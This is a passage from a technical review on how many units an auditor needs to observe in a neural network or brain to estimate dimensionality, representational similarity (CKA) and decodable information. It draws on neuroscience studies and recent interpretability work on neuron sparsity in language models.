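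Wang and colleagues imaged almost the whole brains of larval zebrafish while the fish hunted or behaved spontaneously. They divided each brain into about 2,000 small regions, each probably containing several neurons, and treated each region as a neuron. As they sampled more regions at random, the participation ratio rose and then levelled off. In their analysis, the limit it approaches is the square of the neurons' average variance, divided by the average squared covariance between pairs. This limit is finite as long as typical pairs remain correlated as neurons are added.

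Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues (2026), in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, reached a similar conclusion in mice. They write the participation ratio of N neurons as

PR = N / (1 + v² + (N − 1)(m² + s²))

Here v measures how unequal the neurons' variances are, and m and s are the mean and spread of the covariances between pairs, all relative to the average variance. As N grows, the ratio approaches 1/(m² + s²). This has the same form as the formula of Chun and colleagues but omits the effect of limited recording time.

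A few hundred neurons can look uninformative about a circuit's dimensionality. As a made-up example, suppose v² is 4 in two circuits, and m² + s² is 0.002 in one and 0.0002 in the other. Their participation ratios are 54 and 59 with 300 neurons, and 400 and 1,429 with 10,000. Plots of dimensionality against sample size would be almost identical up to 300 neurons, even though the covariances among those neurons already differ between the circuits.

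Dahmen and colleagues used those covariances to extrapolate the participation ratio to larger populations. Their recordings from mouse visual cortex contained 125 to 520 neurons per session, and the extrapolated ratio levelled off by a few thousand neurons. To check the method, they imaged up to 10,000 neurons in mouse frontal cortex, extrapolated from random subsets of 275, and compared the predictions with direct measurements. On average, the measured value was within one standard deviation of the prediction, and that standard deviation was typically 28% of the measured value. This is good evidence that a random sample can predict the dimensionality of a population more than thirty times its size to within about a quarter.

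Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, seem to contradict both results. They imaged up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex. Half of the variance was in sixteen dimensions related to behaviour, but the number of further dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons, without levelling off.

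They used a different measure, shared variance component analysis. *Dynamic neuronal ensembles encode burst-suppression revealed by cortex-wide optical-electrical interfaces* uses the same method and describes its steps. The method divides the neurons into two sets, finds patterns of activity that the sets share during some periods, and tests whether the sets also share those patterns during other periods. A pattern passes if its shared variance is more than four standard deviations above the average for data with the timing shuffled. Each pattern that passes adds one to the count, however little variance it has.

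The two measures can therefore give opposite answers about the same brain. Suppose that sixteen dimensions share half of the variance equally, and another 1,000 share the other half equally. The count is 1,016 and the participation ratio is 63.0. If 10,000 dimensions share the second half instead of 1,000, the count rises to 10,016 but the participation ratio only to 63.9. However many dimensions share the second half, the ratio cannot exceed 64. Manley and colleagues themselves noted, as Wang and colleagues point out, that estimates based on ordinary principal components often level off. Dahmen and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for measures that ignore how much variance each dimension has.

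The measured dimensionality also depends on which neurons are sampled. Wang and colleagues compared random samples with samples of neurons that behave alike. In their model, the dimensionality of a sample of similar neurons grows as a power of the fraction sampled, without reaching a plateau. If that power were 0.5, a sample of a tenth of the neurons would have about a third of the full dimensionality. Recording every neuron in one anatomical region gives a result between the two, because neighbours tend to behave somewhat alike. In the zebrafish, the correlation between anatomical position and functional similarity was only about 0.34, so anatomical samples gave results close to those of random samples. In a brain area where neighbours are more alike, widening the recorded region could make dimensionality seem to grow without limit.

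Most of the evidence can be reconciled if a modest number of dimensions hold most of the variance and a long tail of others shares the rest. An auditor who reports "about 200 dimensions" from a participation ratio has described only the high-variance dimensions. The tail may contain thousands more, each with little variance, and a rarely used behaviour could depend on one of them.

Recording time also limits measured dimensionality. *Random neural networks match observed dimensionality of neural population recordings* (Zhao, Pasek and Nemenman, 2026) notes that cortical activity often stays correlated with itself for about 100 milliseconds, while a reaching movement lasts about a second. A recording of one movement therefore contains only about ten independent snapshots, and its measured dimensionality is low for almost any circuit. The choice of prompts limits measured dimensionality in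 the same way, because a thousand consecutive tokens from a few documents, or a thousand rewordings of one question, amount to fewer than a thousand independent inputs.

When Zhao and colleagues accounted for the short recording time, a network with entirely random connections matched the dimensionality measured in monkey motor cortex, so low dimensionality alone is not evidence of specially organised wiring. Dahmen and colleagues conclude from their longer recordings that neurons in visual cortex drive one another strongly, but this conclusion concerns the overall strength of the connections and depends on a model of the network. Zhao and colleagues recommend other measurements for finer structure, such as how far the main directions of activity turn when the animal's situation changes.

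### Comparing two models or two versions

An auditor may also want to know whether two layers represent the same inputs in a similar way, for instance in a model before and after an update. Comparing them unit by unit makes little sense if the models have different units. The standard score, centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares relations between inputs instead. Let X and Y contain the activations of the two layers, with the same prompts as rows and each unit's mean subtracted. XXᵀ is then a table of how similar the first layer makes each pair of prompts, and YYᵀ is the same for the second layer. CKA measures the agreement between the two tables:

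CKA = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) / √( tr((XXᵀ)²) · tr((YYᵀ)²) )

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is 1 if the two layers represent the prompts identically apart from a rotation and an overall change of scale, and 0 if their activations vary independently. Rotation doesn't change the score, which makes it suitable for the residual stream, where individual units have no special status.

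Using too few prompts inflates the CKA similarity score. For two unrelated tables of random numbers, a formula by Murphy and colleagues gives a CKA of 0.8 with 100 prompts and 400 units from each model, and 0.29 with 1,000 prompts and the same number of units. A widely used correction from 2012 removes this error.

Using too few units pushes the score down, and the 2012 correction does not help. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, calculated by how much. If γ is the participation ratio of each layer and Q the number of different units sampled from each, then, with every unit scaled to the same variance, the average score is roughly the true CKA divided by 1 + (γ − 1)/Q. Two layers that represent everything identically would receive these scores:

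| True participation ratio of both layers | 100 units from each | 400 units from each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Products of a unit with itself are again the cause. They inflate the denominator, which compares each layer with itself, but are absent from the numerator, which compares different units.

Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, explain the same effect through eigenvectors. Each eigenvector of XXᵀ is a pattern across the prompts, such as high values for questions about dates and low values for code. Using all the units gives the layer's true patterns, but each pattern estimated from a sample is a mixture of several true ones, and the mixture spreads over more of them as the sample gets smaller. Patterns with large eigenvalues are still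 estimated fairly well. When a pattern's eigenvalue is below a threshold that depends on the ratio of prompts to units, the estimate is almost unrelated to the true pattern, so two layers that share the pattern no longer appear to.

Sampling too few units can reverse a ranking of models by similarity. Kang and colleagues compared two artificial models with an artificial brain. The first model shared the brain's three strongest patterns. The second shared the next three and was more similar overall, by a related score that compares the leading patterns. With 200 inputs and only 30 neurons from the brain, the first model scored higher. An auditor who compares several candidate models with a reference may therefore pick the wrong one, even if every score is based on the same small number of units.

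Chun and colleagues correct the problem by again leaving out the products in which a unit or an input coincides with itself. Kang and colleagues instead assume that the true eigenvalues fall off as a power law, calculate how much mixing this implies for the given sample, and search for the true similarities that would best explain the observed ones. Their method recovered a score close to 1 for identical artificial populations from about 20 neurons. When they applied it to 20 of 103 neurons recorded from visual area V2 in primates, it gave higher similarities to various computer models than the raw scores did. The V2 result shows how large the correction can be, but it doesn't show whether the correction is accurate, because nobody knows the true similarities.

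Chun and colleagues tested the estimators on real brain recordings for which the right answer is known. They used recordings from two monkeys that viewed thousands of natural images, with about a thousand electrodes in each animal across three visual areas (V1, V4 and IT, in order of processing). They split the electrodes within one area of one animal into separate groups and compared the groups. Because the groups sample the same population, the true CKA is 1 on average. The older estimators gave much lower scores that depended heavily on the number of electrodes, while the corrected estimator was close to 1 even with very few electrodes.

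After correction, CKA between the two animals was still well below 1, at about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. In another comparison, the correction removed a spurious finding. With the older estimator, V1 appeared to represent different object categories in clearly different ways, which would be surprising in an area that responds mostly to simple visual features. The corrected score was close to 1, which indicates that the representations are very similar.

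An auditor can copy the electrode test by splitting the 400 units at random into two groups of 200 and comparing them, which scores the layer against itself. If the layer's participation ratio is 200, the uncorrected score should be about 0.5. Any further difference between two models has to be detected against that baseline.

Suppose the auditor compares 400 units from a layer in each of two models, both with a participation ratio of 200, and gets an uncorrected score of 0.6. Dividing by 0.67 gives about 0.9, so the two layers are probably very similar. A low uncorrected score is therefore not evidence of a difference unless the auditor knows the dimensionality and the number of units. A low corrected score is evidence that the layers arrange these prompts differently, but it doesn't show that the models behave differently, since later layers may compensate.

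The division does not apply when the auditor has the same 400 units from two versions of one model, because the numerator then also contains products of each unit with its own counterpart. Two identical versions already score 1 with any number of units, so dividing would raise the score above the maximum of 1. Chun and colleagues' estimator has a form for shared units, which they used to compare recordings of the same neurons in repeated trials.

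CKA can be high even when two versions of a layer differ in a low-variance direction, because it gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. Suppose an update removes one direction that held 1% of a layer's variance and changes nothing else. If the layer's participation ratio was 200, the CKA between the two versions is 0.99, even with every unit observed. If the direction held 0.1% of the variance, the CKA is 0.9999.

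## How many units must be observed

A sample of units can give the right dimensionality and still distort the shape of the activations. Twelve months arranged in a circle have a dimensionality of 2, but so do many irregular arrangements in a plane. An auditor who wants to recognise the circle needs enough units to get the distances between the months roughly right. In 2015, Gao and Ganguli outlined a theory of how many neurons an experimenter needs for this. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) developed it in full in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* and tested it on recordings from monkeys. According to the theory, the number depends mainly on how complex the task is and how much error is acceptable.

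### Neuronal task complexity

When a monkey reaches for a target, the activity of its motor cortex, averaged over many repeats, traces a path through a space with one axis per neuron. The reach takes about 600 milliseconds, and in one monkey the pattern of activity took about 126 milliseconds to change appreciably. The path could therefore pass through only about five distinct patterns and could not span many more dimensions than that, even with millions of neurons.

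If the monkey reaches in all directions, the pattern also changes with the angle of the reach. The largest possible number of dimensions is then roughly the number for time multiplied by the number for angle. Gao and colleagues call this product the neuronal task complexity, or NTC:

NTC = C · (L₁/λ₁) · (L₂/λ₂) · … · (L_J/λ_J)

Here J is the number of task parameters and L₁ is the range of the first one. Its correlation length, λ₁, is how far one has to move along that parameter before the activity becomes appreciably different. The constant C is about 0.8^J if the similarity between patterns falls off along a bell curve. The NTC is therefore the volume of the task's parameter space, measured in correlation lengths. (Gao and colleagues write K for the number of parameters, but K already stands for the number of independent directions in the activity.)

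They prove that the participation ratio of M recorded neurons cannot exceed either M or the NTC. For a single parameter such as time, the proof starts from a table of how similar the activity is at every pair of moments. The participation ratio is the square of the sum of the table's diagonal entries, divided by the sum of the squares of all its entries. Replacing each entry with the average for all pairs the same time apart leaves the numerator unchanged and cannot increase the denominator, so it cannot lower the ratio. Setting the similarity of distant moments to zero raises the ratio further. The remaining table depends only on the duration and the correlation time, and its participation ratio is the NTC.

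Suppose a language model is given prompts that differ only in a temperature they mention, between 0 and 100 degrees. If a layer's activations change appreciably only every 10 degrees, the NTC is about 8, so the activations have at most about 8 dimensions. This limit is the same whether the auditor sees 400 units or all 4,096, and only more varied prompts could raise it. Most audit prompts, however, differ in too many ways to describe with a few parameters. For unrelated inputs, the NTC is the number of inputs, so 1,000 prompts give a limit of 1,000 dimensions, which is not very informative.

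When the NTC is known, it helps explain why dimensionality is low. If the dimensionality is close to the number of units, the auditor probably needs more units. If it is close to the NTC, more units would add little, because the task is too simple to produce richer activity. There is evidence that the network itself restricts the activity only if the dimensionality is far below both numbers. Gao and colleagues built an artificial network like this, with an NTC of 102 but a dimensionality of 40, by wiring it to amplify a small set of patterns.

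### Why a random sample of units keeps the shape

The squared distance between two activation vectors is a sum with one term per unit. If many units contribute to it, the sum of a random M of the N terms, multiplied by N/M, gives a good estimate of the total. If almost all of the distance comes from one unit, the estimate is far too low when the sample misses that unit and far too high when it includes it.

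Gao and colleagues use random projections to make this precise. A random projection measures data along M randomly chosen directions, each a mixture of all N units. Mathematicians had already worked out how well such measurements preserve distances. If the activations are randomly oriented relative to the units, recording M random units is equivalent to a random projection, so the same results apply.

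In the theory, ε is the largest fractional error in any distance after rescaling. With 400 randomly oriented units, a single distance is typically off by about 1/√(2M), or 3.5%. But 1,000 prompts form about half a million pairs, so some distances will be much further off, and a normal approximation puts ε at just under 20%. A classifier that depends only on distances between prompts would therefore work nearly as well on the 400 units as on the full layer.

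Formal guarantees require more units. Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, give a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the classic result on random projections. For P points and a failure probability δ, it is enough to have

M = (8 ln P + 4 ln(2/δ)) / ε²

For 1,000 prompts, an error of 20% and a failure probability of 5%, this gives 1,750 units. Increasing the number of prompts, P, to a million would raise this only to about 3,130 units, because P appears inside a logarithm.

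### The number of units for a given error

The lemma treats the prompts as unrelated points. If the activations instead form a smooth surface (a manifold) described by J parameters, the number of prompts on the surface does not matter. The bound that Gao and colleagues give for this case is

M = (J/ε²) · (c₁ log NTC + c₂ log N + c₃)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are constants. The number of recorded neurons therefore grows with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the task complexity. The total number of neurons, N, also appears only inside a logarithm. In their simulations its effect levelled off above roughly 10,000 neurons.

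The 2015 article by Gao and Ganguli has 1/ε in this bound, but the correct factor is 1/ε². Lahiri and colleagues have 1/ε² in their bounds for points and flat subspaces, as does the review *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) in its bound for manifolds. The square also follows from ordinary sampling, where halving the error takes a sample four times as large. At an error of 10%, using 1/ε gives a tenth of the correct number of units.

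The general formula is of little practical use without values for the constants. Gao and colleagues estimated them by simulating random smooth surfaces with one and two parameters, and arrived at a simpler rule:

M = (log₁₀ NTC + 3.5 J) / ε²

They do not state the base of the logarithm, but base 10 reproduces their own example. For a monkey reaching in three dimensions, they estimate an NTC of 25.4 with three parameters, and about 300 neurons for an error of 20%. The rule gives these numbers of units for three tasks:

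| Task | Error of 30% | Error of 20% | Error of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 parameter, NTC of 10 | 50 | 113 | 450 |
| 3 parameters, NTC of 25 | 132 | 298 | 1,190 |
| 10 parameters, NTC of 10 billion | 500 | 1,125 | 4,500 |

An auditor who wants the rough shape of a simple task needs only tens of units. The largest entry in the table exceeds the layer's 4,096 units. Observing the whole layer leaves no error, so the rule no longer helps in such a case, and the auditor should ask for all the units or accept a larger error. With 400 units, the rule gives worst-case errors of about 11%, 17% and 34% for the three tasks. The row for ten parameters is an extrapolation, because the simulations covered only one and two.

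A sample smaller than a proven bound requires may still be accurate, because proven bounds can be far above what is needed in practice. Lahiri and colleagues report that one earlier bound for manifolds contained constants of around 3,000, and that their own approximate bounds are more than a hundred times tighter. They also give a proven bound that covers every distance within a flat subspace. For 20 dimensions, an error of 20% and a failure probability of 5%, it requires about 34,000 units. In random matrix theory, the worst error is typically about √(K/M), where K is the number of dimensions and M is the number of units, so around 500 units would be enough.

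### The test on reaching monkeys

Gao and colleagues tested both parts of the theory with recordings from 109 neurons in monkey H and 42 in monkey G, made while the monkeys reached in eight directions. They averaged the recordings over about 145 to 220 repeats of each reach. Monkey H had an NTC of 10.5 and a measured dimensionality of 7.1, while monkey G had an NTC of 8.6 and a measured dimensionality of 4.6. Discarding a third or two thirds of H's neurons, or half of G's, hardly changed the dimensionality. When they analysed shorter stretches of the reaches, the dimensionality fell roughly in proportion to the NTC, as the theory predicts if the task is the main limit on dimensionality.

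For the test of shape, they treated the full set of recorded neurons as the truth, drew random subsets, and measured the largest error in distances along the path of activity. They repeated this 200 times for each combination of subset size and path length. For a fixed error, the number of neurons needed grew with the logarithm of the path's duration, as predicted. Random subsets did almost as well as true random projections, so the activity must have been close to randomly oriented.

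The results support the theory within these recordings, but 109 neurons are a tiny part of the roughly 500 million in motor cortex. Gao and colleagues infer that recording all of them would not raise the dimensionality above 10.5 in monkey H. This holds only if the unrecorded neurons vary as smoothly with the task as the recorded ones. They also suggest that simple tasks explain the low dimensionality in many other experiments. They list 20 in which a few dimensions capture much of the activity, but they computed the NTC only for the reaching data. The cap is consistent with the steady growth that Manley and colleagues found in mice, because they recorded ongoing activity, which is not limited by a small set of task parameters.

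### Noisy responses, and trading units for inputs

Averaging over repeats removes most of the noise, but in complex tasks the same situation rarely recurs. Gao and Ganguli therefore also analysed single trials, with M noisy neurons, P stimuli and underlying activity that lies near a flat subspace of K dimensions. If each neuron has a signal-to-noise ratio of SNR, an experimenter can recover K and identify the stimuli roughly when

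M > K, P > K and SNR · √(MP) > K

A recorded table with fewer than K neurons or fewer than K stimuli cannot contain K independent directions. The third condition exists because noise averages out over the whole table, so adding either neurons or stimuli helps.

Suppose a language model's activations contain a weak signal with an SNR of 0.05 and 20 dimensions, and the auditor has 1,000 prompts. The third condition becomes √(1,000 M) > 400, so the auditor needs more than 160 units. Only the product of units and prompts matters in this condition, so 320 units with 500 prompts or 100 units with 1,600 prompts would be equivalent to 160 units with 1,000 prompts. But an auditor with fewer than 20 units would fail however many prompts they ran.

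These rough conditions assume that K is much smaller than M and P, which is barely true with 160 units. Gao and Ganguli also give a fuller version:

SNR · √(M/P) · (√P − √K)² · (√((N−K)/N) − √(K/M) · √((N−M)/N))² ≥ K

For a layer of 4,096 units, this raises the requirement from 160 units to about 620. An auditor observing 400 units would meet the rough conditions but would need about 1,700 prompts, instead of 1,000, to meet the full one. The difference matters because the transition between failed and successful recovery is abrupt. In simulations with 5,000 neurons, it occurred at a boundary that depended on the numbers of neurons and stimuli.

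In recordings from visual cortex, a small sample of neurons was enough to recover the main patterns of shared activity. In *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models* (2016), Williamson, Cowley and colleagues recorded from the primary visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques in front of a blank grey screen. They separated the variation that neurons share from the variation particular to each neuron, then compared sets of 20, 40, 60 and 80 neurons. One pattern, in which the activity of most neurons rose and fell together, accounted for over 60% of the shared variance. This pattern and the next few kept almost the same direction as the researchers added neurons.

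However, the number of shared dimensions kept rising with the number of neurons, from at most 9 in sets of 20 neurons to up to 22 in sets of 80. Tens of neurons were therefore enough to find the dominant patterns but not to count the weak ones. The animals were not performing a task, so the result does not show whether the dominant patterns are the ones that matter for behaviour.

### Does the information level off?

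If each extra neuron kept adding information about a stimulus, a small sample would always miss most of it. If the information levelled off, a fraction of the neurons could provide nearly all of it. Neuroscientists still disagree about which happens in the mouse's primary visual cortex.

They usually measure information with linear Fisher information, which determines how finely a linear decoder can tell similar stimuli apart:

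I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

Here f′ is the change in the neurons' average activity per unit change in the stimulus, and Σ is the covariance of the noise, which is the variation between repeats of the same stimulus. The smallest difference the decoder can detect is proportional to 1/√I. If the neurons' noise is independent, each neuron adds its own share of information, and the total I grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

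Shared noise can be harmful, harmless or helpful, depending on its direction. It imposes a limit when it points along f′, because it then looks like a change in the stimulus. Suppose noise in the eye makes a line tilted at 45 degrees look like one at 46. All the neurons that receive this signal respond as if the line were at 46 degrees, and averaging over more of them cannot correct the error. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that the cortex is especially prone to this problem because its neurons inherit noise from the smaller population that supplies their input.

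In *Information-limiting correlations* (2014), Moreno-Bote and colleagues argued that only noise of this kind can limit information. If I₀ is the information without it, and η is its variance, the total is

I = I₀ / (1 + η I₀)

which can never exceed 1/η. The limiting noise may be only a small part of all the noise, so it is hard to measure directly. Researchers instead look for its effect on how information grows with the number of neurons.

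Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, did this with 273 to 386 neurons per session, in mice that watched drifting stripes. Information about the direction of drift grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When they shuffled the trials separately for each neuron, which removes shared noise, it grew in proportion. They then assumed that each neuron would contribute the same amount, c, if there were no limiting noise, and fitted

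1/I = 1/(cN) + 1/I∞

where I∞ is the limit. This curve fitted nearly all the data better than unlimited growth. Extrapolating it, they estimated that tens of thousands of neurons carry 95% of the limit, out of hundreds of thousands in that area.

Most of those neurons are needed only for the last part of the information. Under this formula, reaching 95% of the limit takes 19 times as many neurons as reaching half of it. If 30,000 neurons carry 95%, about 1,600 carry half and 400 carry about a fifth.

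Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (September 2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*. They reanalysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice that saw stripes at angles between 43 and 47 degrees. They split the noise into directions and measured its strength in each direction and how closely that direction aligned with the signal. Both followed power laws. The strongest noise tended to align with the signal, but not closely enough to limit the information. The exponent for alignment was below the critical value in all five mice. In one mouse it was 1.415, and a limit would require more than 1.859. For that mouse, the information should grow without bound, roughly as the square root of the number of neurons.

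They also explain why a good fit to a curve that levels off does not prove that information has a limit. Kafashan and colleagues assume in their fit that I₀ grows in proportion to the number of neurons. If I₀ can be any increasing function of that number, a curve with a limit can match a finite set of measurements even when the true information keeps growing. In simulated data with unbounded information, a method from another earlier study produced a false limit because it kept only some of the dimensions.

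The more recent study has far larger recordings and does not depend on this assumption, so it weakens the case for a limit that recordings could reach. But it also extrapolates, because it estimated the alignment exponent from samples of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons, and its conclusion holds only if the power laws continue in larger populations. Moosavi and colleagues also accept that the information reaching the retina and the number of neurons in the brain impose limits outside their theory. The disagreement is therefore about whether the information levels off at fewer neurons than the brain contains.

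Both studies found diminishing returns from observing more neurons. When information grows with the square root of the number of neurons, doubling that number raises the information by about 40% and reduces the smallest detectable difference by about 16%. A small sample may therefore be enough for a coarse distinction even if it contains little of the total information.

Predicting how activity will develop over time can require far more neurons than decoding. Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues (2025), in *Latent computing by biological neural networks*, argue that thousands of neurons may be enough for near-optimal decoding, but that millions may be necessary to predict activity over several seconds. In a simplified model of a circuit with two stable states, the error in the estimated dynamics was proportional to the time scale of the computation divided by the square root of the number of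 recorded neurons. A computation ten times slower would need a hundred times as many neurons for the same accuracy. They derived this relationship for networks that run continuously in time, and it may not hold for a transformer.

### Variation between prompts instead of noise

The dispute over visual cortex concerns how responses vary between repeats of the same stimulus, and a language model with fixed weights has almost no such variation. By the neuroscientists' definition, even a single unit that responds differently to two fixed prompts therefore provides almost unlimited information for distinguishing them, so it isn't useful to ask whether this information levels off as more units are observed.

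An auditor wants to distinguish categories of prompts, such as true and false statements, and not just two particular prompts. Statements within each category differ in topic, length and wording, and these differences act as noise. Some of them may shift the activations in the same direction as the signal. If familiar wording shifts the activations exactly as truth does, a false statement in familiar wording could look just like a true one in unfamiliar wording. Observing more units from that layer would not separate them, because the two effects coincide across the whole layer. The auditor would need another layer, or prompts that vary truth and familiarity independently.

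A layer also has a fixed number of units, so the auditor needs to know only how much better a decoder would do with all 4,096, not with infinitely many. The auditor can measure the decoder's accuracy on random subsets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 units. If accuracy is still rising at 400, the missing units probably contain useful information. If it has stopped rising, extra units of the same kind probably add little, although the argument by Moosavi and colleagues is a reason not to treat a plateau as proof.

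The single-trial conditions also apply here, with the same change in the meaning of noise, but they may be too optimistic. They are usually derived by assuming that the noise in each entry of the table is independent. Differences in topic or style affect many units at once, so averaging over units does not reduce them the way it reduces independent noise.

### What the estimates assume

A small sample of units preserves distances only if the activity is randomly oriented. If a difference between two prompts is confined to one unit, an auditor with 400 of 4,096 units has a 90% chance of missing it. Gao and colleagues simulated moderately sparse activity and found that the number of neurons needed still grew only with the logarithm of the task's size, though it was higher and grew faster than for randomly oriented activity. The addition in calendar questions is much sparser than that, with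 only 28 neurons doing it. A random tenth of their MLP would miss all 28 about 5% of the time, and would usually contain too few to show how they work together. Random orientation is more plausible in the residual stream than among MLP neurons, but it has to be tested for each model and layer.

The cap on dimensionality and the bound for manifolds both assume smoothness, meaning that similar inputs produce similar activations. An auditor estimates the correlation length from the prompts they have run. If none of those prompts contains a phrase that makes the activations jump to a completely different pattern, the estimated correlation length will be too long and the NTC too low. The auditor could then conclude that the layer has at most eight dimensions when it has many more. Observing every unit would not correct this mistake, because the prompts would still lack the phrase.

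The theory also assumes that the unseen units resemble the seen ones. Gao and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail if neurons with similar roles sit close together, or if the circuit contains several types of cell. Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg (2022), in *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data*, simulated avalanches of activity on a grid. A random sample of units roughly preserved the distribution of avalanche sizes, but a square window of neighbouring units produced peaks in the distribution that were absent from the full system.

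A block of adjacent units in an AI model may give a similarly limited view. If the 400 units all come from one attention head's output, before the model mixes it with the output of other heads, they may represent that head accurately but misrepresent the layer. Gao and colleagues would apply their theory to each brain region separately, and an auditor should do the same for each layer.

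## Which units and layers to ask for

A random sample of units works well when many units share the information. Researchers can check for this sharing in an artificial network by recording a whole layer and comparing what a probe can decode from all its units with what it can decode from a small random sample of them.

### How much a random subset contains

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) compared two linear probes on image classifiers, one trained on all the units in the last layer before the output and the other on a random subset of them. It measured the accuracy of both on new tasks. In ResNet50, an image network with 2,048 units in that layer, a probe trained on a random 20% of the units came within 5% of the full-layer probe's accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories.

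They define the redundancy of a layer for a given task as

DR = 1 − f/N

where N is the number of units and f is the smallest number of random units that keeps, on average, a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy. They estimated the average from five random draws of each size. The share of units needed to keep 90% of the full accuracy varied widely between tasks:

| Network (units in the layer) | CIFAR10, 10 classes | Pets, 37 classes | CIFAR100, 100 classes | Flowers, 102 classes |
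|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 (384) | 30% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet50 (2,048) | 10% | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| VGG16 (4,096) | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more units. But the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet50 needs no more units for 37 breeds of cat and dog than for CIFAR10's ten categories. VGG16 has as many units in this layer as the auditor's model has in its residual stream. A sample of 400 units would be about twice as many as the two easier tasks need and about half as many as the two harder ones need.

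Different random draws gave nearly the same average accuracy, but when the researchers dropped units, a few classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy. An auditor could therefore decode most properties well from a sample and still fail to decode the one the audit is about.

Similarity scores do not reveal this problem. The CKA between a random subset and the whole layer hardly varied across datasets, although the probes' accuracy varied a lot. A subset can reproduce the main arrangement of the inputs but still lack the detail needed to tell 102 kinds of flower apart.

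Nanda and colleagues also compared random units with principal components, which are the mixtures of units that capture the most variance. Random units did worse than the same number of top components when they made up less than about 20% of the layer, and about equally well above that. This suggests that a large enough random sample captures most of the variance that any sample of its size could. Random sampling only works this well in a wide layer. When the researchers trained versions of ResNet50 with fewer units in this layer, the units became less redundant, and a version with eight units needed more than 90% of them.

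The evidence from language models is less direct. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) tested embeddings, which are single vectors that summarise a text for searching or sorting. One of their models, gte-Qwen2, is a language model adapted to produce vectors of 3,584 numbers. Keeping only 8 of these numbers barely reduced its accuracy at classifying texts. Keeping 128 lowered its score for grouping texts by topic by about 0.8 points, and keeping 512 lowered its score for retrieving documents by about 1.5 points. They usually kept the first numbers in the vector, but keeping random ones gave similar results. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a study by Takeshita and colleagues in which randomly removing up to half of the numbers did little harm to retrieval or classification.

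These results fit the pattern in image networks, where coarse distinctions need fewer units than fine ones. But developers train embedding models to put useful information into one final vector, and with gte-Qwen2 the user's instructions specify what that vector is for. A middle layer of a model that writes text doesn't have that purpose, and an auditor is often looking for something the prompt didn't ask about. Tsukagoshi and Sasano did not test middle layers of text-writing models, so their percentages are weak guidance for the auditor's 400 units.

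### Properties carried by few neurons

There is good evidence that some computations inside the MLPs depend on few neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. Keeping about 200 neurons was enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and replacing the activations of those neurons instead removed nearly all of it.

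Where one measures matters a great deal. An MLP's output is the sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

in which aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is a fixed vector with one entry for each unit of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many units to account for the behaviour when they used the coordinates of this sum instead of the activations aᵢ. A single neuron generally changes many coordinates at once, which is why a sample of the residual stream can contain traces of neurons the auditor has never observed.

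*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, Goodfire, October 2026) argues that most neurons are individually understandable. Its preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treated the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles". About 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the cutoff for weak activations and the definition of a single job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reached a compatible result by examining what neurons add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

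Hundreds of neurons could share the same job, even if each neuron had only one. The auditor's risk of missing a property depends on how many neurons carry it, and the evidence on that is mixed. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons mostly represent related concepts. When Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, 257 neurons had a sizeable estimated effect on the answer. On most of 50 such questions, though, rescaling one neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

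A model's general ability to predict text depends on many neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these MLPs raised the model's prediction error (loss) by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the loss to the same increase. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts cover everything the model does with a token, so a narrow property may still depend on very few neurons.

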